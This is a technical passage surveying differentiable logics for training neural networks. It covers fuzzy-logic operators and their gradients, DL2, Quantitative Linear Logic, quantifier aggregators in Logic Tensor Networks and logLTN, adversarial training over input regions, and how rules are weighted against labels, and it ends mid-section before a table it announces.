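The Gödel operators raise only "cushion", as a human supervisor would. But if the output for "cushion" were 0.09 instead of 0.5, and "armrest" were lower still, the whole gradient would switch to lowering "chair". The Łukasiewicz operators give all four outputs gradients of equal size. With the product operators, "cushion" gets the largest gradient, but training also lowers "chair" and "partOf". Training can therefore repair a violation by lowering the network's confidence that the object is a chair.

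These figures are derivatives with respect to the outputs, but training changes the network's parameters. If each output comes from its own sigmoid, the chain rule adds a factor of p(1 − p), where p is the output. This factor is 0.25 for an output of 0.5 and only 0.09 for an output of 0.9. The push on the raw score, which is the sigmoid's input, is then about +0.19 for "cushion" and −0.04 for "chair", so confident outputs are harder to change. This helps here because the network is right about the chair, but it would also make a confident mistake harder to correct.

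### Satisfying a rule by never applying it

The product operators give a reasonable answer for a single violated case, but the cases that already satisfy the rule cause problems because there are so many of them.

If the network classifies an object as a raven that isn't black, the rule "all ravens are black" can't by itself show whether the object is black, is not a raven, or is an exception. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that most things are neither black nor ravens, so "not a raven" is statistically the best guess. The Reichenbach implication pushes the network towards "not a raven" even when the rule is already satisfied. Its derivative for the antecedent is −(1 − c), where c is the truth value of "black". This is close to −1 for any object that is clearly not black, even if the network already gives "raven" a truth value near 0.

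Suppose that 99 of 100 objects have outputs of 0.01 for "raven" and 0.05 for "black", and that the other has 0.9 and 0.2. Only the last one violates the rule. The derivatives over all 100 objects add up to about 95 for lowering "raven" and 1.9 for raising "black", so the consequent gets 2% of the total. Multiplying by the sigmoid's derivative reduces the imbalance, but "black" still gets only about 16%.

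The chair example contains a small case of this. Van Krieken and colleagues multiply the truth values of all four ordered pairs of objects, including each object paired with itself, and get 0.612. The claim that the chair is part of itself has an output of 0.001, but its derivative is −0.50, which is larger in magnitude than the derivative for "chair".

An implication is true whenever its antecedent is false. A network that returned 0 for "raven" on every picture would therefore satisfy "all ravens are black" perfectly, whatever it returned for "black". Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and the truth value does not distinguish it from the ordinary kind. A network that identifies a thousand black ravens and one white one gets the same score as a network that identifies a thousand white swans and one white raven. The rule itself does not penalize returning 0 for ravens, but labelled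 ravens counteract this because returning 0 for them raises the ordinary data loss.

Van Krieken and colleagues designed sigmoidal implications to reduce the imbalance. They take the truth value I of an ordinary implication and pass it through an S-shaped curve that still runs from 0 to 1:

σ_I = [(1 + e^(s/2)) · σ(s · (I − ½)) − 1] / (e^(s/2) − 1)

Here σ is the ordinary sigmoid and s sets the steepness. With s = 9, the curve multiplies the gradient by about 2.3 where I is 0.5 and by about 0.1 where I is close to 1, so cases that already satisfy the rule contribute much less to it. In the example with a hundred objects, the consequent's share rises from 2% to 8%. The curve is equally flat near 0, which weakens the correction of the worst violations. A logarithm in the "for all" step can offset this, because it divides the gradient by the truth value.

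### A comparison on handwritten digits

Van Krieken and colleagues tested these operators on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They kept the labels for 1% of the pictures and used the rest without labels. One network classified the digits, and a second, trained on both labelled pairs and rules, predicted a relation between two pictures.

In the first task the relation was same(x, y), meaning that both pictures show the same digit. The rules were that two zeros are the same, that anything the same as a zero is a zero, and so on for every digit, and that the relation is symmetric. In the second task it was sum9(x, y), meaning that the two digits add up to nine. One rule gave every picture a partner, and the other listed the ten possible pairs:

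∀x ∀y (sum9(x, y) → (zero(x) ∧ nine(y)) ∨ … ∨ (nine(x) ∧ zero(y)))

They first used matching sets of operators, in which one t-norm determined everything else. The table gives the accuracy on test digits, with S-implications.

| Operators | Rules about "same" | Rules about "sum to nine" |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Gödel | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| Product | 96.5% | 96.1% |

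The result without rules varied by about 0.2 points between runs, so only the product operators clearly helped. In the second task, the Łukasiewicz gradient was zero for the whole run, so the rules had no effect. The comparison isn't quite fair because the product rules had ten times the weight of the others and used a logarithmic version of "for all", which also improved the other systems a lot when they used it.

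The researchers then held most of the operators constant and varied one kind at a time. Among the implications, the Reichenbach and sigmoidal versions both reached 96.3%, Łukasiewicz 96.0% and the Gödel S-implication 95.7%. The Goguen implication (93.6%) and the Gödel R-implication (90.5%) did worse than using no rules.

When "and" and "or" were changed in the second task, the Łukasiewicz operators reached 97.0%, while the Gödel and product operators fell to about 20%. The product "and" was therefore the best choice in a matching set but nearly useless in a mixed one. A good result for an operator in one combination is weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

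They also found that, in the first task, the matching product operators sent 8% of the gradient to consequents and 92% to antecedents. About 72% of the changes to consequents were in the right direction, compared with 10% for random guessing. For antecedents the figure was 99%, but chance would give about the same, because two random digits are rarely both zeros.

Training should be able to lower an antecedent's truth value, which is usually the correct change, at least for rules like these. The Łukasiewicz implication scored 96.0%, while the Gödel R-implication, which differs only in having no gradient for the antecedent, scored 90.5%.

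The best result was 98.0%, achieved by using both sets of rules with the sigmoidal implication and training with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, a variant that adapts the step sizes. Ladder Networks, a semi-supervised method without rules, had already reached 98.9% with only 100 labelled pictures. Adding the rules lengthened training from 35 minutes to almost two hours.

### DL2, a logic made for training

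Fuzzy logic long predates deep learning and was not designed with gradients in mind. In *DL2*, Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues (2019) started from the loss instead. A formula's value is a loss that is 0 when the formula is satisfied and has no upper limit. The system trains networks on logical constraints and can also search for inputs that satisfy a set of constraints. Affeldt and colleagues summarise how DL2 translates formulas into losses.

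- "a ≤ b" becomes max(a − b, 0), the amount by which the comparison fails.
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two losses.
- "A or B" becomes their product, which is 0 if either loss is 0.
- "a ≠ b" becomes a fixed penalty if the two numbers are equal, and 0 otherwise.

The original DL2 has no implication, but the chair rule can be rewritten as "not a chair, or not a part, or a cushion, or an armrest". Suppose an output counts as true if it is at least 0.6 and as false if it is at most 0.4. The four losses are 0.5, 0.55, 0.1 and 0.5, and their product is about 0.014. The derivative for each alternative is the product of the other three losses, so the derivative is largest for the alternative closest to being satisfied. Here that is "cushion", whose derivative is about five times as large as any of the others. DL2 would also lower "chair", but only slightly.

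In return, some familiar laws of logic fail in DL2. "A and A" has twice the loss of A, and "A or A" has the square of A's loss. DL2 also has no operation for "not", so it has to push each negation inwards until it reaches a comparison, which it then reverses. For example, "not (a ≤ b)" becomes "b < a". The loss for "b < a" is the loss for "b ≤ a" plus the fixed penalty for equal numbers, which provides no gradient.

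Fischer and colleagues prove that the loss is 0 exactly when the formula holds. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that this result is of little use because the loss never reaches exactly 0 in practice. The theorem gives no reason to prefer a loss of 0.01 to a loss of 0.1. Another weakness of the loss is that its gradient becomes 0 as soon as a comparison holds, so training doesn't push a network that barely satisfies the rule to satisfy it by a wider margin.

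### An impossibility theorem

All the operators so far have some defect, and Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) proved in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* that this is unavoidable. They were working on Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as the position of a robot arm, and wanted a measure of satisfaction that could serve as a reward during learning.

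A measure of how well a requirement is met should respond to every part of the requirement. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2021) calls this property shadow-lifting, because no condition is left in the shadow of another, and partial progress towards the task increases the measure. Formally, when all the conditions in a conjunction have the same nonzero value, the measure's partial derivative with respect to each of them is positive.

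The theorem is that no "and" can have all three of the following properties:

- idempotence, meaning that "A and A" equals A
- associativity, meaning that the grouping of the conditions makes no difference
- shadow-lifting.

A short argument shows why, at least for smooth functions. Suppose that f has all three properties. Choose two different values a and b, close enough together for f to be strictly increasing in both inputs around them, and let m = f(a, b). Then

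f(a, m) = f(a, f(a, b)) = f(f(a, a), b) = f(a, b)

The second step uses associativity and the third uses idempotence. Since f is strictly increasing in its second input, m equals b. The same argument starting with f(m, b) shows that m equals a. But a and b are different, so no such f exists.

Every designer therefore has to give up at least one of the three.

| | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
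|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas's STL | yes | no | yes |

Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity. In their version, positive values mean "true", and the conjunction of several positive values is a weighted average in which the smallest value has the most weight:

weight of pᵢ = e^(−ν · (pᵢ − p_min) / p_min)

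A larger ν brings the average closer to the minimum. With ν = 1, the conjunction of 1, 1 and 2 is about 1.16. Combining the two ones first and then combining the result with the 2 gives 1.27. The loss therefore depends on how a rule's conditions are bracketed, unless the software always collects them into one list.

The definition of shadow-lifting also covers only conditions with equal values. When the values differ, improving one condition can lower the value of this conjunction. For example, the conjunction of 1 and 2 is 1.27, but that of 1 and 3 is 1.24. Affeldt and colleagues checked many of these properties with the Rocq proof assistant. They found that the original proof of shadow-lifting was incomplete and supplied the missing cases.

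### Quantitative Linear Logic

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, give up idempotence, but only by a controlled amount. Their logic, QLL, uses the whole number line. Values work like losses, so lower means truer, and anything at or below 0 counts as true. The connectives are

A and B = (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

A or B = −(1/p) · log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

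not A = −a

if A then B = b − a

"And" is a smooth version of the maximum, and "or" is a smooth version of the minimum. As the hardness p grows, they approach the exact maximum and minimum. The derivative of "and" with respect to a is e^(pa) / (e^(pa) + e^(pb)). The derivatives with respect to a and b add up to 1, the more badly violated condition gets the larger one, and neither is ever zero. Unlike in DL2, the gradient therefore stays nonzero after the rule is satisfied.

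If A has the value a, "A and A" has the value a + (log 2)/p. With p = 5, that is about 0.14 higher than a, which can produce false alarms. If two conditions both have the value −0.1, each is true, but their conjunction has a value of about +0.04, which counts as false. The guarantee that a value of 0 or less means "true" holds only in the limit of infinite p. "And" also doesn't generally distribute over "or".

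QLL is based on linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. Linear logic treats assumptions as resources that a proof can't freely copy or discard, and it has two kinds of "and". Under the first kind, "A and A" is equivalent to A. QLL's smooth "and" is a softened version of this kind, so it slightly violates that law. The second kind doesn't obey the law. In QLL it is addition, which suits independent claims and distributes over the smooth connectives.

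QLL departs furthest from ordinary usage in its implication. "If A then B" holds when B is at least as true as A, which is a stronger condition than "not A, or B". In the chair rule, with p = 1 and the signs of the four outputs' raw scores reversed so that lower means truer, the antecedent is −1.81 and the consequent is −0.11. Both count as true, but the implication has the value 1.70 and counts as violated, because the network assigns more confidence to the chair than to the cushion. Written as "not a chair, or not a part, or a cushion, or an armrest", the same rule has the value −0.24 and counts as satisfied.

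The choice also affects the gradient. The derivatives of b − a are always +1 and −1, so the gradient never drops to zero and, as in the Łukasiewicz version, is as large for the antecedent as for the consequent. In the "or" form, "cushion" gets 78% of the gradient and "chair" 9%. Someone who uses QLL for rules like this one has to decide which form they mean.

Capucci and colleagues prove a closer link between loss and logic than DL2 offers. For rules without quantifiers, e^(−loss) equals the degree to which the rule holds in their graded sense, so a lower loss always means that the rule holds to a higher degree. This doesn't show how low the loss must be before the rule holds in the ordinary yes-or-no sense. Flinkow and colleagues found that networks trained with QLL matched or beat those trained with the other logics on verified satisfaction, but they say they have no such bound and can't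 fully explain why QLL did so well.

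## How "for all" and "there exists" are computed

The connectives give a rule a truth value for each instance. For "all ravens are black" and a batch of 100 objects, that makes 100 values, which an aggregator combines into the single number that gradient descent needs. "For all" and "there exists" need different aggregators. The choice of aggregator matters most when a rule has exceptions. A single raven painted red can greatly lower the rule's truth value or barely change it, depending on the aggregator.

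### Candidates for "for all"

"All ravens are black" means that the first object satisfies the rule, and the second does, and so on for every object. One option is therefore to apply a t-norm, the function used for "and", repeatedly. The Gödel t-norm then gives the minimum of all the truth values, and the product t-norm gives their product. The Łukasiewicz t-norm gives max(a₁ + … + aₙ − (n − 1), 0), which is of little use for training because it has a nonzero gradient only if the average truth value is above (n − 1)/n. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that this holds for a fraction 1/n! of all possible inputs, or about one in 3.6 million with ten objects.

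The product has a numerical problem. Multiplying 150 truth values of 0.5 gives a number too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer rounds it to 0. Software usually adds the logarithms instead:

log a₁ + log a₂ + … + log aₙ

The same parameters maximise the product and its logarithm, which is a sum of the logarithms of the factors. For labelled examples, this sum is the ordinary loss, −log p added up over the examples, with its sign reversed. Training on the formula "every picture on the dog list is a dog" is therefore standard classification training.

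The remaining candidates are averages. They include the plain mean, the geometric mean (the n-th root of the product) and the generalised mean of errors:

1 − ((1/n) Σ(1 − aᵢ)^p)^(1/p)

Here 1 − aᵢ is the error of instance i, its distance from fully true. With p = 1 the formula gives the mean, and as p grows it approaches the minimum. Badreddine and colleagues made this formula the standard "for all" of Logic Tensor Networks.

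Suppose a rule has four instances with truth values 1, 1, 1 and 0.2. The table shows each aggregator's result and derivatives.

| Aggregator | Value | Derivative for the exception | Derivative for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Geometric mean | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Error mean, p = 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Error mean, p = 6 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Product | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
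| Minimum | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of logarithms | −1.61 | 5 | 1 |

With the plain mean, the derivative is the same for every instance. An instance with truth value 0.2 gets no more correction than one at 0.99, and a single exception among a thousand instances gets a thousandth of the gradient.

The minimum sends the whole gradient to the worst instance. This is efficient if the network has made a mistake there, but the worst instance may be a real exception to the rule. If the network correctly recognises a red raven, the minimum concentrates the whole correction on that correct answer. It also wastes computation, because the software has to evaluate every instance but only one gets a gradient.

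For the sum of logarithms, the derivative with respect to aᵢ is 1/aᵢ, regardless of the other instances. This also helps correct confident mistakes, because the 1/a cancels the a in the sigmoid's derivative, a(1 − a), leaving 1 − a. If an output is 0.01 and should be 1, the gradient on its raw score is 0.99, compared with 0.0099/n under the plain mean.

### How p sets the tolerance for exceptions

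If a fraction f of the instances have truth value 0 and the rest have truth value 1, the generalised mean of errors is 1 − f^(1/p). When 1% of instances are exceptions, the rule's truth value is 0.99 at p = 1, 0.9 at p = 2 and 0.54 at p = 6. The value stays at 0.9 or above if exceptions make up at most 10% of instances at p = 1, 1% at p = 2 and one in a million at p = 6.

A developer can therefore choose a different p for each rule. In the toy example about smoking, Badreddine and colleagues used p = 6 for the rules that friendship is mutual and that nobody is their own friend, because they wanted no exceptions to either. They used p = 2 for the other rules. With fourteen people, the rule about mutual friendship has 196 instances, and a single complete violation lowers its value to 0.93 at p = 2 but to 0.59 at p = 6.

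A high p also concentrates training on the instances with the largest errors. The derivative for an instance is proportional to (1 − aᵢ)^(p−1), where 1 − aᵢ is the instance's error. An instance with an error of 0.8 gets the same gradient as one with an error of 0.1 at p = 1, eight times as much at p = 2 and about 33,000 times as much at p = 6. At p = 6, a few mislabelled pictures could dominate the gradient of a whole batch.

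For this reason, Badreddine and colleagues advise against focusing on outliers during training, when outliers can trap the optimiser in a poor solution. They raise p to 5 when they query the trained network, because someone asking whether a rule holds usually wants to know about the exceptions. A rule can therefore have a high truth value in training and a much lower one when the same network is queried, so a reported truth value means little without the value of p.

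When every truth value is 1, computing the derivative of the generalised mean involves a division by 0. The small shift that keeps inputs to the connectives away from 0 and 1 also prevents this.

### Candidates for "there exists"

The maximum of the candidates' truth values is the obvious choice for "there exists", since one true case is enough. But its gradient goes only to the candidate with the highest truth value, so training on "everyone has a friend" would strengthen one friendship per person and ignore the rest, even if several were real.

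The product version of "or" gives 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ). This works for a few candidates, but many weak ones can combine into a high truth value. A hundred candidates with truth values of 0.05 each give 0.994, even though none of them is convincing.

Logic Tensor Networks use the generalised mean:

((1/n) Σ aᵢ^p)^(1/p)

For the truth values 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, this gives 0.28 at p = 1, 0.41 at p = 2 and 0.63 at p = 6, and the result approaches the maximum, 0.8, as p increases. When both aggregators use the same p, "for all x, A" has the same value as "there is no x for which A is false".

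The generalised mean has its own defect, as van Krieken and colleagues point out. It reaches 1 only if every candidate is fully true. At p = 6, its value is 0.68 if exactly one of ten candidates is true, and 0.32 if exactly one of a thousand is. Training can therefore keep raising the other candidates after it has found a good one, unless something else, such as a softmax, holds them down.

At p = 1, "for all" and "there exists" are both the plain mean and have the same value and the same gradient.

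### The order of quantifiers, and empty sets

The order of "for all" and "there exists" matters. "Everyone has a friend" can be true when "someone is everyone's friend" is false. Suppose "everyone" means Alice and Bob, and the possible friends are Carol and Dan. Alice's only friend is Carol, and Bob's only friend is Dan. Computing "for all" as a minimum and "there exists" as a maximum gives 1 for the first formula and 0 for the second. Using the plain mean for both quantifiers gives 0.5 for each formula. With p = 2 for "for all" and p = 6 for "there exists", the values are 0.89 and 0.29, so a higher p restores most of the distinction.

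Swapping two "for all" quantifiers can change the result in Real Logic, unlike in classical logic. Badreddine and colleagues note that "for all x, for all y", the reverse order, and a single quantifier over all pairs agree only if the aggregator is bisymmetric, meaning it gives the same result whether it combines the rows of a table first or the columns. The generalised mean does this on a complete table with one value of p. The results can differ if the two quantifiers have different values of p, or if a guard removes more cases from some rows than from others. For example, if a guard leaves x₁ with one false case and x₂ with nine true ones, the mean over all ten cases is 0.9, but averaging each row first gives 0 and 1, whose mean is 0.5.

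If a guard leaves no cases, "for all" is 1 and "there exists" is 0. With t-norms, these values follow from the definitions, because starting a product at 1, or a maximum at 0, doesn't affect the result. A mean of no numbers is undefined, so Logic Tensor Networks use the same values by convention.

Both values are constants and provide no gradient. In the digit-addition task, suppose someone mistypes a sum as 25. No two digits add up to 25, so "there exists" is 0 for that example whatever the network does. In a batch of 32 with p = 6, this one error keeps the truth value of the whole formula at or below 0.44.

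### Raising p during training

Badreddine and colleagues compared three settings of p for "there exists" on the harder version of the addition task, in which each number has two digits. They tried p = 1 throughout, p = 2 throughout, and a schedule that gradually raised p from 1 to 6. Starting at p = 2 gave poor results. The schedule was the most promising, and p = 1 also trained well.

An untrained network cannot yet tell the digits apart, so its ten outputs for a picture are all near 0.1, with small random differences. The truth value of a combination of four digits is the product of four such outputs. If the outputs are all 0.12 for one combination and all 0.08 for another, the truth values are about 0.0002 and 0.00004.

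The derivative of the generalised mean with respect to each combination's value aᵢ is proportional to aᵢ^(p−1). At p = 1, the two combinations get equal gradients. At p = 2, the first gets five times as much as the second, and at p = 6, over 3,000 times. Starting with a high p reinforces whichever combination happened to come out highest, which is usually wrong.

Equal gradients work better at the start because the correct digits are always among the permitted combinations, while the incorrect ones vary from example to example. Over many examples, the correct digits are therefore reinforced the most. Once the network's predictions reflect the data, a higher p can sharpen them.

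Even if p = 1 trains well, it can give a true formula a low truth value. A sum of 130 has 69 possible combinations. A perfect network would give one of them a truth value of 1 and the others 0, so the formula would get only 1/69, or about 0.014. At p = 6 it would get 0.49. Neither value is close to 1, but 0.014 makes the formula look false.

Even with the schedule, the optimiser got stuck at the start in about one run in five. Badreddine and colleagues therefore ran every method 15 times and reported the best ten runs.

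### Working entirely in logarithms

Adding logarithms works well for "for all" when it is the outermost part of a formula, but not when it is inside a connective. In "all u are P, or all v are Q", each "for all" returns a logarithm, but "or" takes truth values from 0 to 1. Rewriting the formula as "for all u and all v, u is P or v is Q" avoids this, but if u and v each range over 1,000 individuals, the software has to evaluate a million pairs.

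*logLTN* solves this by keeping every truth value as a logarithm from beginning to end.

- "And" adds the logarithms, as before.
- "For all" averages them.
- "Or" and "there exists" use a function called LogMeanExp, (1/α) · log((1/n) Σ e^(α·log aᵢ)).
- "Not" applies only to single predicates, so the software first rewrites every formula to push negations inwards. "If A then B" becomes "not A, or B".

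Since e^(α·log a) equals a^α, LogMeanExp is the logarithm of the generalised mean with p = α. It therefore also needs a schedule, and the experiments raised α from 1 to 4. LogMeanExp can't exceed the maximum, and falls short of it by at most log(n)/α. A more common function, LogSumExp, leaves out the division by n, so it can exceed the maximum by up to log(n)/α, which allows truth values above 1. In one experiment its output reached 5, which corresponds to a truth value of about 150.

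Negation needs a numerical trick. If a sigmoid output has a raw score of z = 20, a 32-bit computer rounds the output to exactly 1, and the logarithm of its negation becomes minus infinity. The identity

log(1 − σ(z)) = log σ(z) − z

gives the correct answer, −20.

Pushing negations inwards can change a formula's truth value, because product "and" and maximum "or" do not obey De Morgan's laws. If A and B are both 0.5, "not (A and B)" is 0.75, but "not A, or not B" is 0.5. *logLTN* proves that, with the exact maximum for "or", the rewritten formula never has a higher truth value than the original, so satisfying the rewritten formula is enough to satisfy the original.

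### Averaging, and what the experiments found

Summing logarithms favours rules with more instances. The derivatives with respect to the logarithms add up to m for a "for all" rule with m instances, but only to 1 for a "there exists" rule, however many candidates it has. Averaging the logarithms makes both totals 1, but it also turns the product into a geometric mean, so one exception matters less as the number of instances grows. If one instance has a truth value of 0.2 and the rest have 1, the result is 0.67 with four instances and 0.998 with a thousand.

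*logLTN* tests these choices on three tasks. One was to sort 801 samples of gene activity into five clusters without labels, in the hope that the clusters would match five types of cancer. The network had three rules: every sample belongs to a cluster, every cluster contains a sample, and very similar samples share a cluster. The first rule ranges over 801 samples, while the second ranges over only five clusters. With summed logarithms, the network did not follow the second rule.

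Another task was two-digit addition, with either 1,500 or 15,000 training examples. The table gives the average score and the spread between runs. For clustering, a score of 1 means perfect agreement with the cancer types, and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Version | Clustering | Addition, 1,500 examples | Addition, 15,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product connectives, summed logarithms | 0.37 ± 0.18 | 88.4% ± 1.0 | 95.4% ± 0.3 |
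| Error mean, p = 2 | 0.71 ± 0.10 | 62.8% ± 37.2 | 80.3% ± 32.8 |
| Error mean, p = 6 | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 30.5% ± 34.2 | 95.1% ± 0.6 |
| logLTN | 0.71 ± 0.06 | 88.3% ± 0.8 | 95.6% ± 0.5 |
| logLTN with summed logarithms | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 88.5% ± 0.9 | 95.6% ± 0.4 |
| logLTN with the maximum | 0.35 ± 0.17 | 48.4% ± 36.8 | 80.8% ± 32.6 |
| logLTN with LogSumExp | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 75.4% ± 30.0 | 95.3% ± 0.5 |

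Replacing the average with a sum halves logLTN's clustering score but makes no difference to the addition task, which has only one rule and so nothing to balance. Using the plain maximum hurts both tasks. The evidence for LogMeanExp over LogSumExp is weaker, since the two clearly differ only on the small addition task, where results vary very widely.

The error means with p = 2 and p = 6 use the standard operators of Logic Tensor Networks, including the schedule for "there exists". Their results on addition vary widely because some runs got stuck. Reporting only the best ten of 15 runs, as Badreddine and colleagues did, leaves out most of this instability.

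The third task used photographs, with only 5% of the training data labelled. The network had to classify objects into 59 types and decide which were parts of which, using rules such as "the parts of a bottle are a cap and a body". A violation is a wrong answer that also breaks one of these rules, such as classifying a bottle as part of a cap.

| Version | Part-of score | Type accuracy | Violations |
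|---|---|---|---|
| Product connectives, summed logarithms | 71.4 ± 10.4 | 53.4% | 16,313 |
| Error mean, p = 2 | 18.6 ± 28.2 | 1.9% | 1,196 |
| Error mean, p = 6 | 64.9 ± 3.1 | 34.5% | 24,325 |
| logLTN | 69.6 ± 4.3 | 55.5% | 10,708 |

The network with the fewest violations had by far the worst type accuracy, 1.9%, which is about what random guessing would achieve. It gave nearly every object a type that few rules mention, such as "background", and predicted that nothing was part of anything, so it could break hardly any rules. The same error mean also combined the separate formulas into one loss, and at p = 2 the 57 rules outweighed the three formulas that contained the labels. At p = 6, accuracy was much better, but violations were twenty times as common.

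logLTN had 34% fewer violations than summed logarithms, with similar accuracy. Its main advantage over the older versions is that it did reasonably well on all three tasks, whereas each of the others failed on at least one.

### Rules over infinitely many inputs

All these aggregators need a finite list of truth values, but a rule such as "no small change to this picture changes its classification" covers infinitely many inputs. A developer could average over a sample of a thousand changed pictures, but if one in a million breaks the rule, the sample will contain no violation 99.9% of the time. Even an exact average over all small changes would be 0.999999. The average is the wrong measure because an attacker needs only one violation.

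DL2's designers therefore separated rules that relate training examples to one another from rules about whole regions around an example. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) observes that in DL2's original experiments, ordinary training already satisfied some of the rules about training examples, which left little to improve. The one large gain was for a rule that the outputs for two pictures may differ by at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the pictures. On a collection of clothing pictures, DL2 raised the share of sampled pairs that obeyed this rule from 5.62% to 99.78%, but this does not show whether the network also obeys it for pictures between the sampled ones.

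For rules about regions, DL2 and several later systems train on the worst input they can find. Flinkow and colleagues write the objective as

min_θ E[ L_data(x̂, ŷ) + λ · max_{x ∈ B(x̂)} L_rule(x, ŷ) ]

Here E is the average over training examples x̂ with labels ŷ, and B(x̂) contains every input in which no pixel differs from x̂ by more than ε. The inner maximization finds the input in B(x̂) with the highest loss for the rule, and the outer minimization adjusts the network's parameters to lower that loss. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same two-step process for training networks to resist small changes to their inputs.

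Nobody can check every point in the region, so the usual method is projected gradient ascent, which works as follows.

1. Start at the training picture or at a random point near it.
2. Keep the network's parameters fixed and compute the derivative of the rule's loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
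5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then update the parameters to reduce the loss at the final point.

Affeldt and colleagues explain that DL2's method works for any rule of the form "for all x, if P(x) then S(x)". It searches only the inputs that satisfy P for the one with the highest loss for S. If P describes the input rather than the network's outputs, training can't satisfy the rule by making P false, as it can with "raven" in "all ravens are black".

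In effect, the inner search computes "for all" as a minimum over the region, while the outer step still takes a mean over the training examples. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* interprets quantifiers using an average over the worst points, and includes this arrangement as a special case.

The search can miss the worst input, because gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum. Its success also depends on the logic used for the rule. The search often starts where the rule already holds. DL2's loss is flat there and gives no direction in which to look for a violation, whereas Quantitative Linear Logic still has a gradient. Even with a good gradient, failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists. Proving that requires a verifier. The search also takes a lot of computation, since ten steps of ascent require ten extra forward and backward passes through the network for every parameter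 update.

The choice of ε brings back the problem of real exceptions. If ε is large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, the search may well find an 8, and training will then teach the network to classify it as a 3.

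## One loss for a whole knowledge base

The aggregators reduce each formula to one truth value, but a knowledge base usually contains several formulas and gradient descent needs a single number. Logic Tensor Networks therefore aggregate once more, this time over the formulas:

satisfaction level = SatAgg(truth value of formula 1, …, truth value of formula n)

L = 1 − satisfaction level

SatAgg is usually the same function as "for all", the generalised mean of errors, with p = 2. Training searches for the parameters that give the highest satisfaction level.

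### The training loop

1. Give the networks and any learned embeddings random parameters.
2. Draw a mini-batch of data and assign it to the variables.
3. Run the networks to get a truth value for each predicate on each case.
4. Apply the connectives and quantifiers to get one truth value per formula.
5. Combine these into the satisfaction level and subtract it from 1.
6. Compute the gradient of this loss and update the parameters.
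7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for a fixed number of passes through the data.

Badreddine and colleagues start with a classifier that has only two formulas. The data are 100 random points in a square, half of them for training, and a point is positive if it lies near the centre. The variable x₊ lists the positive points, x₋ lists the negative ones, and A is a small network with a sigmoid output:

∀x₊ A(x₊)

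∀x₋ ¬A(x₋)

With p = 2, the first formula has the truth value 1 − √(mean of (1 − A(x))² over the positive points), and the second has 1 − √(mean of A(x)² over the negative points). SatAgg squares the two errors again, which cancels the inner square roots:

L = √( ½ · mean₊ (1 − A(x))² + ½ · mean₋ A(x)² )

This is the root-mean-square error, except that each class gets half the total weight, however many points it has. With 10 positive points and 40 negative ones, each positive point has four times the weight of a negative one. An ordinary loss would weight all 50 points equally, so writing the labels as two formulas changes the balance between the classes.

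### Full accuracy at a satisfaction level of 0.7

Suppose the network returns 0.7 for every positive point and 0.3 for every negative one. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies every point correctly. But both formulas have a truth value of 0.7, so the satisfaction level is also 0.7, and training will keep pushing the outputs towards 1 and 0. Unlike accuracy, satisfaction depends on how far each output is from its target.

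In Badreddine and colleagues' iris task, accuracy came close to 100% after about 100 passes through the data. The satisfaction level kept rising for the rest of the 500 passes, to a little over 0.8.

A much worse network can also have a satisfaction level of 0.7. If 9% of the outputs in each class are completely wrong and the rest are perfect, the loss is √0.09 = 0.3, and the level is again 0.7. The level is useful for following one training run, but it can't replace a test of accuracy.

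### Labels as formulas, or a separate loss

The two-formula classifier passes labels and rules through the same aggregator. The other common design, the weighted sum L_data + λ · L_rules, keeps an ordinary prediction loss for the labels.

*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* describes rules in this role as regularisation, an extra term that discourages some solutions without replacing the labels. Developers can add such a term to an existing training program without changing anything else. Writing labels as formulas lets them express precise labels, vague labels and rules in a single language.

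The two designs are equivalent when a system uses product operators and adds the logarithms. The label formulas then give the usual −log p loss, as *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) also notes, and the rules have weight λ = 1.

With other aggregators, the design without λ still has weights, but they are harder to see. Under SatAgg with p = 2, the gradient for a formula is proportional to its shortfall from 1, so a formula at 0.5 gets ten times the gradient of one at 0.95. The weights therefore change throughout training, and a rule that the data contradict keeps a large weight because it never gets close to 1. The number of formulas also matters. In the photograph experiment, 57 rules outweighed three label formulas. *logLTN* averages logarithms, which gives every formula equal weight, but a developer may have good reason to weight a label more heavily than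 a rule of thumb.

### Choosing the weight of the rules

If λ is too small, the network breaks the rules. *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (2022) trained a network to produce movement paths, one of which had to avoid a ball. At the default weight, the path slightly violated the rule because the network was also learning to imitate an example path. With a weight of 4, the path avoided the ball.

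Giving logical regularisation too much weight harms predictions. In *Neural Logic Reasoning* (2020), a network that solved logical equations was 83.5% accurate without logical regularisation and 94.4% accurate with it, but performance fell again when the weight was too high.

To find a good value of λ, *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* tried 15 values from 0 to 10 for each combination of data set, rule and logic. The rules were about which classes resemble each other, for example that a car is more like a truck than like a dog. The table gives some results for clothing pictures.

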